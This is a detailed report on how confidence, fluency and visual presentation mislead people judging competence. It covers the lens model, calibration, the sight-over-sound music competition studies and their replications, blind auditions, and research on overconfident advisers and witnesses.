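# Confidence, fluency and presentation as misleading cues of competence

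## How people judge what they cannot check

People often have to judge things they lack the knowledge to assess. A patient decides whether to trust a diagnosis, a juror weighs the testimony of a forensic chemist, and a manager who has never written a program hires a programmer. The easiest cues for them to observe are usually manner and appearance, such as how sure the chemist sounds or how smoothly the programmer's application reads. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much these cues sway people, and whether people do badly by relying on them.

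In this report, a *judge* is anyone who has to assess a claim, a person or a piece of work. The *substance* is the quality the judge has to assess, such as whether a diagnosis is correct. A *surface cue* is a feature the judge can notice without assessing the substance. Surface cues can be informative. If a surgeon sounds sure because she has done an operation four hundred times, her tone is real evidence of her skill for a patient who could not follow the details.

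### The lens model

The usual framework for such problems is the lens model of the perception psychologist Egon Brunswik. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the idea to his colleague Fritz Heider, and the experiments and measurement to Brunswik. The model gets its name because a person sees the quality in question only through a set of imperfect indicators, as if through a lens.

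The hidden quality, which researchers call the criterion, is on one side of the lens, and the judgment is on the other. The criterion might be tomorrow's weather or a school-leaver's future college grades. The cues between the criterion and the judgment might be today's temperature, or school marks and test scores. A cue's link to the criterion is its *cue validity*, or how closely the cue goes with the quality (Brunswik's term was "ecological validity"). Its link to the judgment is its *cue weight*, or how strongly the cue affects the judgment. When someone guesses strangers' ages from their grey hair, the validity is the correlation between greyness and age, and the weight is the correlation between greyness and the guesses. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* points out that a cue's validity and weight need not correspond.

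A cue misleads when people give it more weight than its validity warrants. Suppose that essays which look one grade better than average are in substance a third of a grade better. A marker who adds a third of a grade for appearance is using the cue correctly, but one who adds a whole grade overrates those essays by two-thirds of a grade. Comparing correlations is a rougher test, because a judge who has only one cue and applies it consistently will give verdicts that correlate perfectly with it, however weak it is, and may still be making the best possible use of it. People who overweight one cue often neglect a better one. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models that had to tell truthful reviews from fake ones treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had a correlation of only .03 with the truth. The models ignored first-person pronouns, the most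 valid single cue.

The lens model also comes with an equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts. In its simplest form it reads

r = G × R_e × R_s

where r is the correlation between judgment and criterion. G measures how well the judge's weights match the weights that would predict the criterion best. R_e measures how predictable the criterion is from the cues at all, and R_s how consistently the judge applies his own weights from one case to the next. (The full version adds a term for whatever a simple weighted sum of cues leaves out.) Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and found averages of 0.81 for matching, 0.79 for predictability and 0.80 for consistency. Average accuracy was 0.55. So people's weights are off, though not wildly, and much of their error comes from the world: a judge with perfect weights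 and perfect consistency would have got only to about 0.79. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues, at 0.71 against 0.88 in the others. Most judgments of a doctor or a job applicant probably belong in that harder group.

Asking judges which cues they used only partly reveals what influenced them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies judgment analysis to people rating AI answers, describes the standard alternative, policy capturing. Researchers collect many verdicts on items whose cues vary and estimate each cue's weight from the pattern. The weights judges report only partly match these estimates. This does not necessarily mean that judges misreport their reasons, since the features an analyst counts may not be the qualities they had in mind. A more direct method changes one cue and holds everything else fixed, so any systematic shift in the verdict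 measures that cue's weight. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) uses this method on language models and distinguishes recognising a relevant cue from being influenced by it. For example, a judge may know which of two sources has the better record but hardly change his choice when the records are swapped.

### Confidence, fluency and presentation

Fluency, expressed confidence and visible presentation often arrive together, in the assured speaker with the good slides, but they work differently.

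"Fluency" has two senses. *Processing fluency* is the ease a person feels when reading, hearing or thinking about something. *Polished prose* is text that is grammatical, well organised and assured. Either can occur without the other, since an elegant paragraph of contract law can be hard for a newcomer to read, and a clumsy advertising slogan can feel effortless at the hundredth hearing. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, attribute the feeling of ease to repetition, a familiar structure, and perceptual features such as strong contrast between print and background. Coherence and rhyme also make sentences easier to process. People feel the total ease and seem unable to tell which source it came from. According to Schwarz (2023), this is how a statement can come to seem true even when the ease comes only from incidental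 influences.

*Truth feels easy* points to a further limit on felt ease as a guide to truth. It reports that readers found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true, but that this advantage disappeared for statements whose truth they did not know. Ease went with what readers already believed, so it is least useful to people who cannot check a claim.

*Visible presentation* is what people see, such as a violinist's gestures, a lecturer's clothes or the layout of a report. Unlike polished prose, it can influence people's judgment of competence even when they don't understand a word.

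*Expressed confidence is* the certainty that a speaker or text conveys through tone, words such as "definitely", or a number. It may differ a good deal from the certainty the speaker feels. The *confidence heuristic* is the tendency to judge a more confident source as more accurate or knowledgeable. Psychologists have tested it in experiments with cautious and overconfident advisers. How well the heuristic works depends on two properties of the speaker that are easily confused.

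*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a calibrated speaker is 80% confident in their claims, 80% of those claims are right. *Discrimination*, which psychologists also call resolution or sensitivity, is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate the two with a contrived example. A woman answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% of them right. She rates every right answer as 90% likely to be correct and every wrong one as 80% likely. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident, but her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones.

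Conversely, a weather forecaster who works where it rains on 60% of days is perfectly calibrated if he announces a 60% chance of rain every morning, but his forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened or the answer was right, 0 if not) and averages it, so that lower is better. It breaks down into three parts:

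score = variance of the outcomes + miscalibration − resolution

For the woman in the example, this gives 0.24 + 0.262 − 0.24 = 0.262. Her resolution is as high as possible and cancels the first term, leaving only miscalibration. The forecaster has no miscalibration and no resolution, so he scores 0.24. His lower score is slightly better by this measure, even though only her confidence helps distinguish one outcome from the other.

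Which of them is more useful depends on how well the listener knows them. A colleague who has worked with the woman for a year will have learned that she is wrong when she says "80%", but a stranger will believe both of her numbers because both are high. Real people tend to show a milder version of her pattern. The doctors in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* were overconfident overall but still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

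### Why relying on the surface can be reasonable

A judge who uses a surface cue is not necessarily being lazy or gullible. Research on perception offers a way to work out how much weight such a cue deserves. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, a study of how people combine sight and the sense of balance to estimate how far they have moved, sets out the formula. Take two readings of the same quantity, each correct on average but scattered around the true value. If their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, and the judge has no prior opinion, the best estimate is a weighted average in which each reading gets weight in proportion to 1/variance. Variance measures the scatter, so a reading with a quarter of the variance earns four times the weight. For a surface reading and a substance reading:

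surface weight = (1/surface variance) ÷ (1/surface variance + 1/substance variance)

In an invented example, a layperson and an expert rate a technical report on a ten-point scale. Each forms one impression from how the report looks and sounds, with variance 1, and another from its argument. The layperson can barely follow the argument, so his impression of it has variance 4, while the expert's has variance 0.25.

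The layperson should give the surface reading a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the expert should give it 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the report looks like an 8 and its argument reads like a 3, the best estimate each can make from their evidence is 7 for the layperson and 4 for the expert.

Combining the surface with the argument helps the layperson a lot, reducing his variance from 4 with the argument alone to 0.8. It helps the expert very little, reducing hers from 0.25 to 0.2. If she used the layperson's weights, her variance would rise to 0.65, more than twice what it would be if she ignored the surface entirely. Because a surface weight of 0.8 is sensible for the layperson but a mistake for the expert, nobody can tell from a large cue weight alone that a judge has gone wrong.

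People do not always combine cues as well as the formula, which weights each cue by its reliability. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* cites many studies in which the brain weights sensory cues this way. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, however, people who could both see and feel an object judged its weight more precisely than with the better single cue, but less precisely than the formula predicts. Social cues are probably harder still, because people have a lifetime of practice judging how reliable their own eyesight is, and much less judging how reliable a stranger's confident tone is.

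The calculation assumes that a person's readings of the report's appearance and its argument are independent and unbiased. If an attractive layout makes him kinder to the argument, he counts part of the same impression twice. Bias does more damage than this overlap. Suppose a new tool adds 3 points to how the report looks without changing its argument, and nobody knows. The layperson's verdict rises by 2.4 points and the expert's by 0.6. On these figures, if the hidden inflation exceeds about 2.2 points, the layperson would judge better from his own poor reading of the argument alone than from both readings combined.

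### How a cue loses its value

*Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* stresses that a cue's validity depends on the setting. The same tone of voice can therefore be a more reliable sign of competence in one setting than in another.

In another invented example, an adviser is right 60% of the time. He sounds sure in 80% of his right answers and 40% of his wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 48 are sure and right and 16 are sure and wrong, so a sure answer is right 75% of the time (48 out of 64). His hesitation is also informative, because only a third of his hesitant answers are right. He then finds that clients like certainty, and begins to sound sure as often when he is wrong as when he is right.

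| Per 100 answers | Sounds sure in 40% of wrong answers | Sounds sure in 80% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sure and right | 48 | 48 |
| Sure and wrong | 16 | 32 |
| Chance that a sure answer is right | 75% | 60% |
| Chance that a hesitant answer is right | 33% | 60% |

The adviser knows as much as before, but his tone no longer helps the client judge which answers are right. His sure answers are now right only 60% of the time, the same as his overall record. A client who still treats them as 75% reliable overrates them by 15 percentage points, and one who acts on every sure answer now acts on twice as many wrong ones.

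By Bayes' theorem, the cue's value depends on how often it appears with right answers relative to wrong ones. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones sound sure, the ratio is 2, and a sure tone doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 3:2 to 3:1. If 80% of both sound sure, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3:2. Sounding sure more often makes the cue less useful only if it brings this ratio closer to 1. This is less likely to happen when less able people find the cue difficult to produce, which is the idea behind what economists call costly signals.

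The same arithmetic applies to the feeling that a statement is easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to defend this feeling as a cue to truth. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The chance that an easy statement is true then equals the share of true statements among all those a person has met. If that share is above half, they argue, a person is justified in relying on ease. But by "reliable" they mean better than a coin toss. In their own illustration, 90 of 100 familiar statements are true, and people accept 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, so 58 of their 100 judgments are correct. Someone who accepted all 100 statements would be right 90 times. Under the equal-ease assumption, the feeling doesn't help people tell true statements from false ones, just as the tone of an adviser who always sounds equally sure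 doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

A statement that feels easy can be far more likely to be true than a random statement and still probably be false. Reber and Unkelbach include a reviewer's calculation in a footnote that illustrates this. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true ones feel easy, compared with one in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement then has about a one-in-four chance of being true, which is below even odds but about 250 times the chance for a random statement. Whether true statements feel easy more often than false ones is an empirical question. Reber and Unkelbach give reasons to expect that they do, for instance that any fact has one true version and countless false ones, so people should meet the true version more often. They also concede that there is little direct evidence.

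A judge can in principle keep up with such changes. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) describes how people new to a task first follow the cues that stand out, then shift towards the valid ones as they see how each case turns out. Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about how the cues relate to the outcome was the most helpful feedback. If the adviser has learned to sound sure, his client may get neither the outcomes nor this information. A client who cannot tell which answers were wrong cannot notice that the wrong ones have begun to sound like the right ones, and he will keep giving the adviser's tone the weight it used to deserve.

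## Picking the winners of music competitions from silent video

In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay reported that people picked the winners of real music competitions better from silent video than from sound recordings. Tsay, a classically trained musician and a researcher at University College London, was testing most people's belief that sound should decide a competition and that how the players look should matter much less. Researchers now call the finding the *sight-over-sound effect*.

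### Six seconds of three finalists

Tsay used ten international classical competitions, most of them for piano. For each competition, participants got a six-second clip of each of the top three finalists and guessed which one the jury had chosen as the winner. Random guessing would score 33%. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) report the results of all seven experiments, along with their own replication, in *When eyes outvote ears*.

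In the first experiment, people chose whether to work from sound, silent video or both. A correct guess earned a bonus, which was smaller for those who chose both. Of the participants, 58.5% chose sound, 27.4% accepted the smaller bonus to have both, and about 14% chose silent video.

In the next four experiments, Tsay decided what people saw or heard.

| Participants | Silent video | Sound | Both |
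|---|---|---|---|
| 106 novices, each tested on silent video and on sound | 52.5% | 25.5% | – |
| 185 novices in three separate groups | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| 35 professional musicians, each tested on silent video and on sound | 46.6% | 20.5% | – |
| 103 professional musicians in three separate groups | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% |

The professionals did no better than people with little or no experience of classical music. Oddly, both groups also did worse than chance when they judged from sound. Random guessing would pick the winner a third of the time, so a score of 20% or 25% means that listeners tended to prefer players whom the jury had placed second or third.

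Tsay then tried to identify which cues the viewers were using. In the sixth experiment, 89 people watched clips reduced to moving outlines, which removed most of the detail of faces and clothes. They still picked the winner 48.8% of the time, so movement alone seems to have been enough.

In the seventh experiment, 262 people chose the player in each set who best fitted each of six adjectives, such as "creative" or "passionate", instead of guessing who had won. The player they found most passionate in silent video was the real winner 59.6% of the time, a higher rate than any group in the earlier experiments achieved by trying to name the winner directly. The player who looked most confident was the winner only 37.4% of the time, and "confident" was the one adjective for which silent video had no significant advantage over sound. So confidence was probably not what led the viewers and the jury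 to pick the same players.

A year later Tsay published six experiments on ensembles. Novices who watched silent clips of a whole ensemble picked the winner from three finalists between 46% and 55% of the time. When the clip showed only the leader, such as the first violinist of a string quartet, they were right 41% to 44% of the time. When it showed only another member, they did no better than chance. Professional musicians were right 40.1% of the time when they saw the whole ensemble, but did no better than chance when they saw only the leader.

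### Repeating the test with old and new clips

Two teams used Tsay's own clips. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, tested 375 people on nine of the ten original sets and found the same pattern, but much weaker. With silent video, participants picked the winner 38.7% of the time, or about one more winner for every 19 sets than they would have by guessing. Tsay's comparable group of novices had picked one more for every eight.

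In *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, the other team, Wilbiks and Yi (2022), showed the ensemble clips to 96 novices, who scored 35.0%. The sample was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tsay's. A replication atlas lists the outcome as a failure in its entry on FORRT's *The vision heuristic*. Wilbiks and Yi claim in their abstract that they found the same null result for sound alone and for sound with video, but they tested only silent video. Their result is evidence against the idea that novices can pick winning ensembles by sight, but it cannot show whether sight works better than sound.

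In their second study, Mehr and colleagues paired each winner with the runner-up and used different six-second excerpts. In their third, they paired winners with players who had dropped out earlier, to make the difference in quality easier to notice. *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality* (Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues, 2023) used both kinds of pair in one experiment. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the hypotheses and analysis before the team collected its data. The 155 Japanese participants judged pianists and players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a fretless folk lute. For each instrument, they each judged five pairs of first- and second-placed players and five pairs of a winner and a lower-placed player, in both silent and sound-only versions.

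Mehr and colleagues had also noticed that Tsay's videos were inconsistent. Only some showed the player's hands, some players wore revealing outfits, and some cameras moved while others stayed still. The outline clips don't fully address this problem, because they still show the camera's angle and movement. Mehr and colleagues predicted that the effect would disappear with properly matched clips.

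Two later studies compared performers who had played the same piece and been filmed from similar angles. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), in *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators’ musical experience and auditory-visual integration*, used Japanese high-school brass bands. Vogt and colleagues used violinists in the semi-finals of four international competitions, and each of their clips contained a complete musical passage of 16 to 25 seconds.

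| Study | People | Comparison | Chance | Silent video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehr and colleagues, study 1 | 375 | Tsay's three finalists | 33% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, study 2 | 300 | Winner and runner-up, new clips | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, study 3 | 150 | Winner and lower-placed player | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
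| Wilbiks and Yi | 96 | Tsay's three ensembles | 33% | 35.0% | – | – |
| Chiba and colleagues, piano | 155 | First and second place | 50% | better | worse | – |
| Chiba and colleagues, piano | 155 | First and lower place | 50% | equal | equal | – |
| Chiba and colleagues, shamisen | 155 | First and second place | 50% | equal | equal | – |
| Chiba and colleagues, shamisen | 155 | First and lower place | 50% | worse | better | – |
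| Samma and colleagues | 301 | Three brass bands | 33% | 40.9% | 35.6% | 35.5% |
| Vogt and colleagues | 104 | Three violinists | 33% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

The violinists' results counted against the prediction that matching would abolish the effect, because their silent clips produced a score close to Tsay's highest. The brass band results fit the prediction better. Scores from silent video were above chance, but the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant.

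The violin result comes from only four competitions, and each person judged only two of them in any one condition. If every viewer had recognised the winner of one competition and guessed at the other three, the average would have been 50%. That case is extreme, but it shows how much one unusual competition could change the result. The clips were also imperfectly matched, since at least one from the Menuhin Competition showed a different room.

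Vogt and colleagues had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Mehr and colleagues found with Tsay's clips, which weakens their null results more than their positive one. For example, their viewers scored 38.0% with picture and sound together, which did not differ significantly from chance. Mehr and colleagues found almost the same score for silent video, but theirs differed significantly from chance because they tested more people and used more sets of clips.

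### What counts as a failed replication

Mehr and colleagues called their second study a failure to replicate because participants who watched silent video picked the winner 51.1% of the time, no better than the 50% expected by chance. Chiba and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that a sight-over-sound effect is a difference between the sight and sound conditions, and that Mehr and colleagues had mostly compared each condition with chance.

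Chiba and colleagues compared the two conditions directly and found that participants picked winners more accurately from silent video than from sound in the first two studies. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.57 in the first study and 0.42 in the second. In the third study, participants did better with sound, with a *d* of 1.2.

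Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. In the second study, people did do better with silent video than with sound, but only because the listeners scored below chance while the viewers scored at chance. The video would not have helped a viewer work out which pianist had won, except by sparing them a misleading sound clip.

Comparing sets of three with pairs raises another problem. As Mehr and colleagues note, someone who can always rule out the weakest of three players and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. So participants in Tsay's experiments could have reached their scores of around 50% without being able to tell the best player from the second best.

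The model that Vogt and colleagues use, signal detection theory, gives a rough way to put the two tasks on one scale. It assumes that each clip leaves an impression made up of the player's real appeal plus random noise, and that the viewer picks the strongest impression. The winner's average lead, measured in units of the noise, is called *d*′. If the losers are equally appealing on average, the chance of picking the winner from a pair is

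P(correct) = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A score of 38.7% on sets of three corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.18, which would give about 55% on pairs. Tsay's 46.4% corresponds to about 0.43, or 62% on pairs.

The second study's result of 51.1% had a margin of error from 47.7% to 54.5%. This range rules out an effect as large as Tsay's for those clips, but it conflicts much less clearly with the small effect in the first study, which had its own margin of error. Calling one study a success and the other a failure exaggerates the difference between them.

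### When the finalists are nearly equal

The third study by Mehr and colleagues looks like a complete reversal, with listeners finding the winner 68.4% of the time and viewers of silent video only 45.2%. The obvious explanation is the size of the difference in quality between the players. A few seconds of sound may be enough to identify a clearly weaker player, but two finalists in a major competition may play six seconds of Liszt about equally well, which gives a listener little basis for choosing between them.

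Chiba and colleagues tested this explanation, and its central prediction held for both instruments. When the gap in quality between performers was wider, the advantage shifted from sight towards sound. Sight was well ahead for closely matched pianists (*d* = 0.71), while sound was moderately ahead for shamisen players far apart in the rankings (*d* just under 0.4). In the other two comparisons, the difference was too small to matter by a standard the team had set in advance.

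A wide gap between performers makes sound more useful, but it does not guarantee that sound will be a better guide than silent video. Chiba and colleagues used the same widely spaced piano pairs as Mehr and colleagues but did not reproduce their large advantage for sound. They suspect that the pairs were not so widely spaced, since three of the five lower-placed pianists were third-place finishers or semi-finalists. They admit that this doesn't explain why American novices had judged the same pairs so well by ear.

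Tsay's own work includes two other exceptions. With clips from youth competitions, where players differ more than in professional ones, people did about equally well by eye and by ear (70% against 69% in one experiment, 56% against 53% in another). When Tsay paired top-ten orchestras with regional or university ones, people still did better with silent video (64.3%) than with sound (53.0%). A famous orchestra may look like one because of its hall, its dress or the quality of the filming, which would help viewers choose correctly without telling them anything about the playing.

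Even when the gap is small, sight gives an advantage only if there is something useful to see. Chiba and colleagues point out that the shamisen players mostly wore casual clothes, moved less than the pianists and were filmed with a fixed camera. Several early masters of the instrument were blind, and the researchers speculate that this may have steered the tradition away from visual display.

Each group had only five pairs, so individual clips also affected the results. In one piano pair, viewers did worse than chance, perhaps because the winner made unusual faces while her rival looked composed. In one shamisen pair, a surface cue in the sound itself may have misled listeners, because the lower-placed player's hard-bodied, tightly strung instrument had a striking tone.

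### What expertise changes

The professionals in Tsay's experiments were no better than novices at picking winners by ear. Similarly, Mehr and colleagues found that participants' scores on a listening test, which asked whether pairs of melodies or rhythms were the same, did not predict who could pick the winners.

Neither study matched the participants' expertise to the music, so neither result shows that expertise is useless. Samma and colleagues note that Tsay had orchestral musicians judge mostly pianists. Their own study separated 171 people who had played in brass bands from 78 other musicians and 52 non-musicians.

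| Group | Silent video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass band musicians | 37.1% | 39.4% | 36.6% |
| Other musicians | 49.5% | 29.4% | 31.6% |
| Non-musicians | 43.2% | 35.7% | 37.9% |

Only the brass band musicians beat chance by ear, and they showed no advantage for sight. The other musicians had about as many years of training but showed a strong sight-over-sound effect. Knowing how a brass band should sound seems to have helped where general musical knowledge did not.

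Vogt and colleagues similarly found that professional violinists and violists did better from sound than people who had never played either instrument, but they tested only six professionals. The brass band result is also modest, since 39.4% is six points above guessing and only 21 of the other musicians watched the silent clips. Together, the results suggest that familiarity with the particular kind of music helps people, at least a little, to hear differences that other musicians miss.

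### Agreeing with a jury is not the same as recognising skill

All these studies treat the result of a real competition as the right answer, but the juries watched the players as well as hearing them. If jurors favour the pianist who sways with feeling, and a viewer of the silent clip does too, the viewer is marked correct even if another pianist played better.

An article in The Conversation objects to Tsay's conclusion. It argues that finalists in a prestigious competition are among the best players in the world, so the differences in quality between them are probably tiny, and that jurors often disagree. On this view, silent video helps people match the verdict because it gives them the same biases as the jury, which doesn't show that most people judge music by eye most of the time.

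In the lens model, viewers' success at picking winners from silent video shows that a player's appearance correlates with the jury's judgment, but not how well it correlates with the quality of the playing, which is the cue's validity. At least three explanations fit the same results. Irrelevant display may have swayed the jury. Better players may move differently because they are better, in which case the jury could have reached the same verdict from the sound alone. Or the jury may have deliberately rewarded stage presence as part of a good performance.

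Tsay's own reading combines the first and third. In an interview for WGBH's *How to win that music competition* (2013), she said that the juries had "heavily overweighted visual information at the expense of sound". But she did not think their judgments were necessarily superficial. She argued that sight may be better than sound at conveying passion, involvement and creativity, which are part of a high-quality performance. If she is right, it is less clear that the juries gave sight too much weight, and the right weight depends on what the prize is for.

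Researchers could separate these explanations by having a second jury hear the same players from behind a screen and using its verdict as the right answer. If people watching silent video could still pick the winner, they would be picking up something that could also be heard. If their advantage disappeared, the original jury had probably responded to the display itself. None of the studies in the table used such a jury.

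The scores also give little support to Tsay's broader claim that people depend mainly on sight when they judge music. If her participants did, adding sound to the video should have made little difference, but accuracy at picking the winner was lower with sound. It fell from 46.4% to 35.4% for the novices in separate groups, and from 47.0% to 29.5% for the professionals. In both cases, the score for video with sound was closer to the score for sound alone. Vogt and colleagues found the same with violinists, but in the rerun by Mehr and colleagues, the score for video with sound was closer to the score for silent video.

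People who weighted sight and sound by how reliably each predicted the jury's choice would have done no worse with the music added to the video. Tsay's participants seem to have given sound too much weight when guessing that choice, which fits their stated belief that sound matters most. If anyone in these experiments relied too much on sight, it was more likely the jurors than the participants.

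### What six seconds can show

The juries heard far more than six seconds of each performance. They could notice a memory lapse in the slow movement or the way a pianist built towards a climax, which a short clip will usually miss. But a habit of moving expressively is probably visible in almost any six seconds. This may be one reason why short clips favour sight over sound, whatever the juries themselves responded to.

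The choice of excerpt matters for the same reason. Mehr and colleagues acknowledge that their second study may have used passages too easy to reveal differences between the players, and that Tsay's clips may have happened to show more visual flair. Chiba and colleagues later used the alternative piano clips from that second study and again found an advantage for sight, so Tsay's choice of excerpts cannot be the whole explanation.

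Longer clips have not yet solved the problem. Listeners still scored only 35.1% with violin excerpts of up to 25 seconds. Those excerpts also came from the semi-finals, while the right answer was the winner of the whole competition, so part of what decided the prize happened after the clips were recorded.

Chiba and colleagues suggest letting expert judges see and hear full performances and measuring how often they agree with the real jury. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how impressive any of the scores are. A viewer who scored 47% from six silent seconds would have done nearly as well as the experts if they agreed with the jury only 50% of the time on sets of three, but would have picked up only a small part of what the jury knew if they agreed 90% of the time.

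### Auditions behind a screen

Orchestras can stop appearance from influencing a jury by putting the player behind a screen. In the best-known study of the practice, published in 2000, the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse used audition records from the late 1950s to 1995 to compare how women fared with and without a screen. According to Wilbiks and Yi's summary, the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired.

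People usually quote the 30% figure from Goldin and Rouse's study, but it is easy to misread. Goldin and Rouse estimated that the switch to screens could explain about 30% of the *rise* in the proportion of women among new hires. Wilbiks and Yi report it as a 30% increase in the proportion itself. If women had gone from 10% to 30% of new hires, the screens would account for 6 of those 20 percentage points by Goldin and Rouse's estimate, but only 3 by Wilbiks and Yi's version.

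Goldin and Rouse also conceded in their abstract that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one effect persistently went the other way. Later critics argued that the estimates were too noisy to support the strong claims people based on them. They included Christina Hoff Sommers, who wrote about the study's "blind spots" in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019. Chiba and colleagues cite her article when they describe the effect of screens on racial and gender bias as still controversial.

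Chiba and colleagues' data offer weak evidence of why hiding performers behind a screen might help women. In the 13 pairs where a man had competed against a woman, viewers of the silent clips picked the winner 64% of the time on average when it was the man and 56% when it was the woman. But only four of the 13 winners were women, and Chiba and colleagues had not designed the study to test for bias, so they treat the difference as inconclusive.

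A screen has one advantage that does not depend on these estimates. It prevents jurors from giving weight to dress, gestures or looks, which helps an orchestra that wants to choose by sound. The competition studies suggest that the screen matters most in the last round, when the remaining players are hardest to tell apart by ear. Removing it for the final would therefore expose the jury to appearance when it is most likely to decide the result.

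A screen also hides any useful visual information. This matters little when choosing a violinist for the back of the section, but more when choosing a soloist who has to hold an audience. Goldin and Rouse's records show who advanced and who got the job, but not whether the players chosen from behind a screen were also the better musicians.

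## Choosing between a cautious and an overconfident adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone tested whether an adviser's certainty impresses people even when it is unwarranted. College students compared two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would go up. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

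### The same predictions, 15 points surer

Price and Stone created the overconfident adviser by exaggerating the cautious adviser's forecasts. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the two always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, but the overconfident adviser was 15 percentage points more confident. If the cautious adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%. Each predicted the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks correctly, so neither was better at it.

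Two-thirds of the students still said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. His confidence also made him seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it affected how many stocks the students thought he had predicted correctly. Price and Stone attributed these results to what they called the confidence heuristic.

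Sah and colleagues mention another possible explanation, from earlier work by Keren and Teigen. Suppose, for simplicity, that both advisers get the same 18 of 24 calls right, and that the cautious one is always 75% sure and the overconfident one always 90% sure. The cautious adviser is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21. But the overconfident adviser's forecast is closer to the outcome on each of the 18 correct calls, so a student who asks after each stock which adviser came closer will score it 18 to 6 for the overconfident one. That student is paying attention to the results but ignoring how badly the overconfident adviser missed on the other six.

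How much a preference for the overconfident adviser would hurt a real client depends on how he uses the advice. If he only wants to know which way each stock will go, the two advisers are equally good. If he borrows money to buy any stock with at least an 80% chance of rising, the overconfident adviser will lead him to borrow for stocks that should be given only a 65% chance.

### When confidence deserves to persuade

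Price and Stone did not know that Thomas and McFadyen had already proposed a confidence heuristic in 1995. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) credit Thomas and McFadyen and describe their version as a game-theoretic account which assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. If two people want the same outcome but one knows more, these habits lead both to the better-informed choice, even when the one who knows more can't explain why she is right.

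This version applies only when the speaker and listener share an interest. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has no reason to trust his confident tone. Many paid advisers share their clients' interests more than the dealer does but less than a friend would.

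Pulford and colleagues tested the cooperative case with pairs of people who earned money for identifying a suspect from nine photographs. Each person had a police-style composite picture that the other could not see. One picture was a good likeness and the other was a poor one. The pair could talk before each of them chose.

In a pilot study where people worked alone, those with a good likeness found the target 73% of the time and were on average 71% confident when they did. Those with a poor likeness found the target only 7% of the time and were 38% confident when they picked someone else. Confidence was therefore an informative cue, and the pairs used it. People with better evidence tended to persuade their partners.

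The effect was much larger in a second experiment that used geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third, it was about as strong by instant message as face to face, which suggests that people judged confidence mainly from words rather than from voices or facial expressions. The person with the stronger evidence also typically suggested an answer first, so going first may also have made them more persuasive.

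### What a mistake costs a confident witness

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues proposed an alternative to the simple confidence heuristic in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Under their *calibration hypothesis*, people trust a confident source because they assume its confidence is justified, and they stop trusting it when they learn otherwise.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes their two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure of her testimony or admitted to being uncertain. In half of the versions, she also got a detail wrong, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said he had. When the witness made no error, students found her more credible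 if she was sure, as the simple heuristic predicts. When she got the detail wrong, they found her less credible if she was sure than if she was uncertain.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They first found the confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, and now found the uncertain one more credible.

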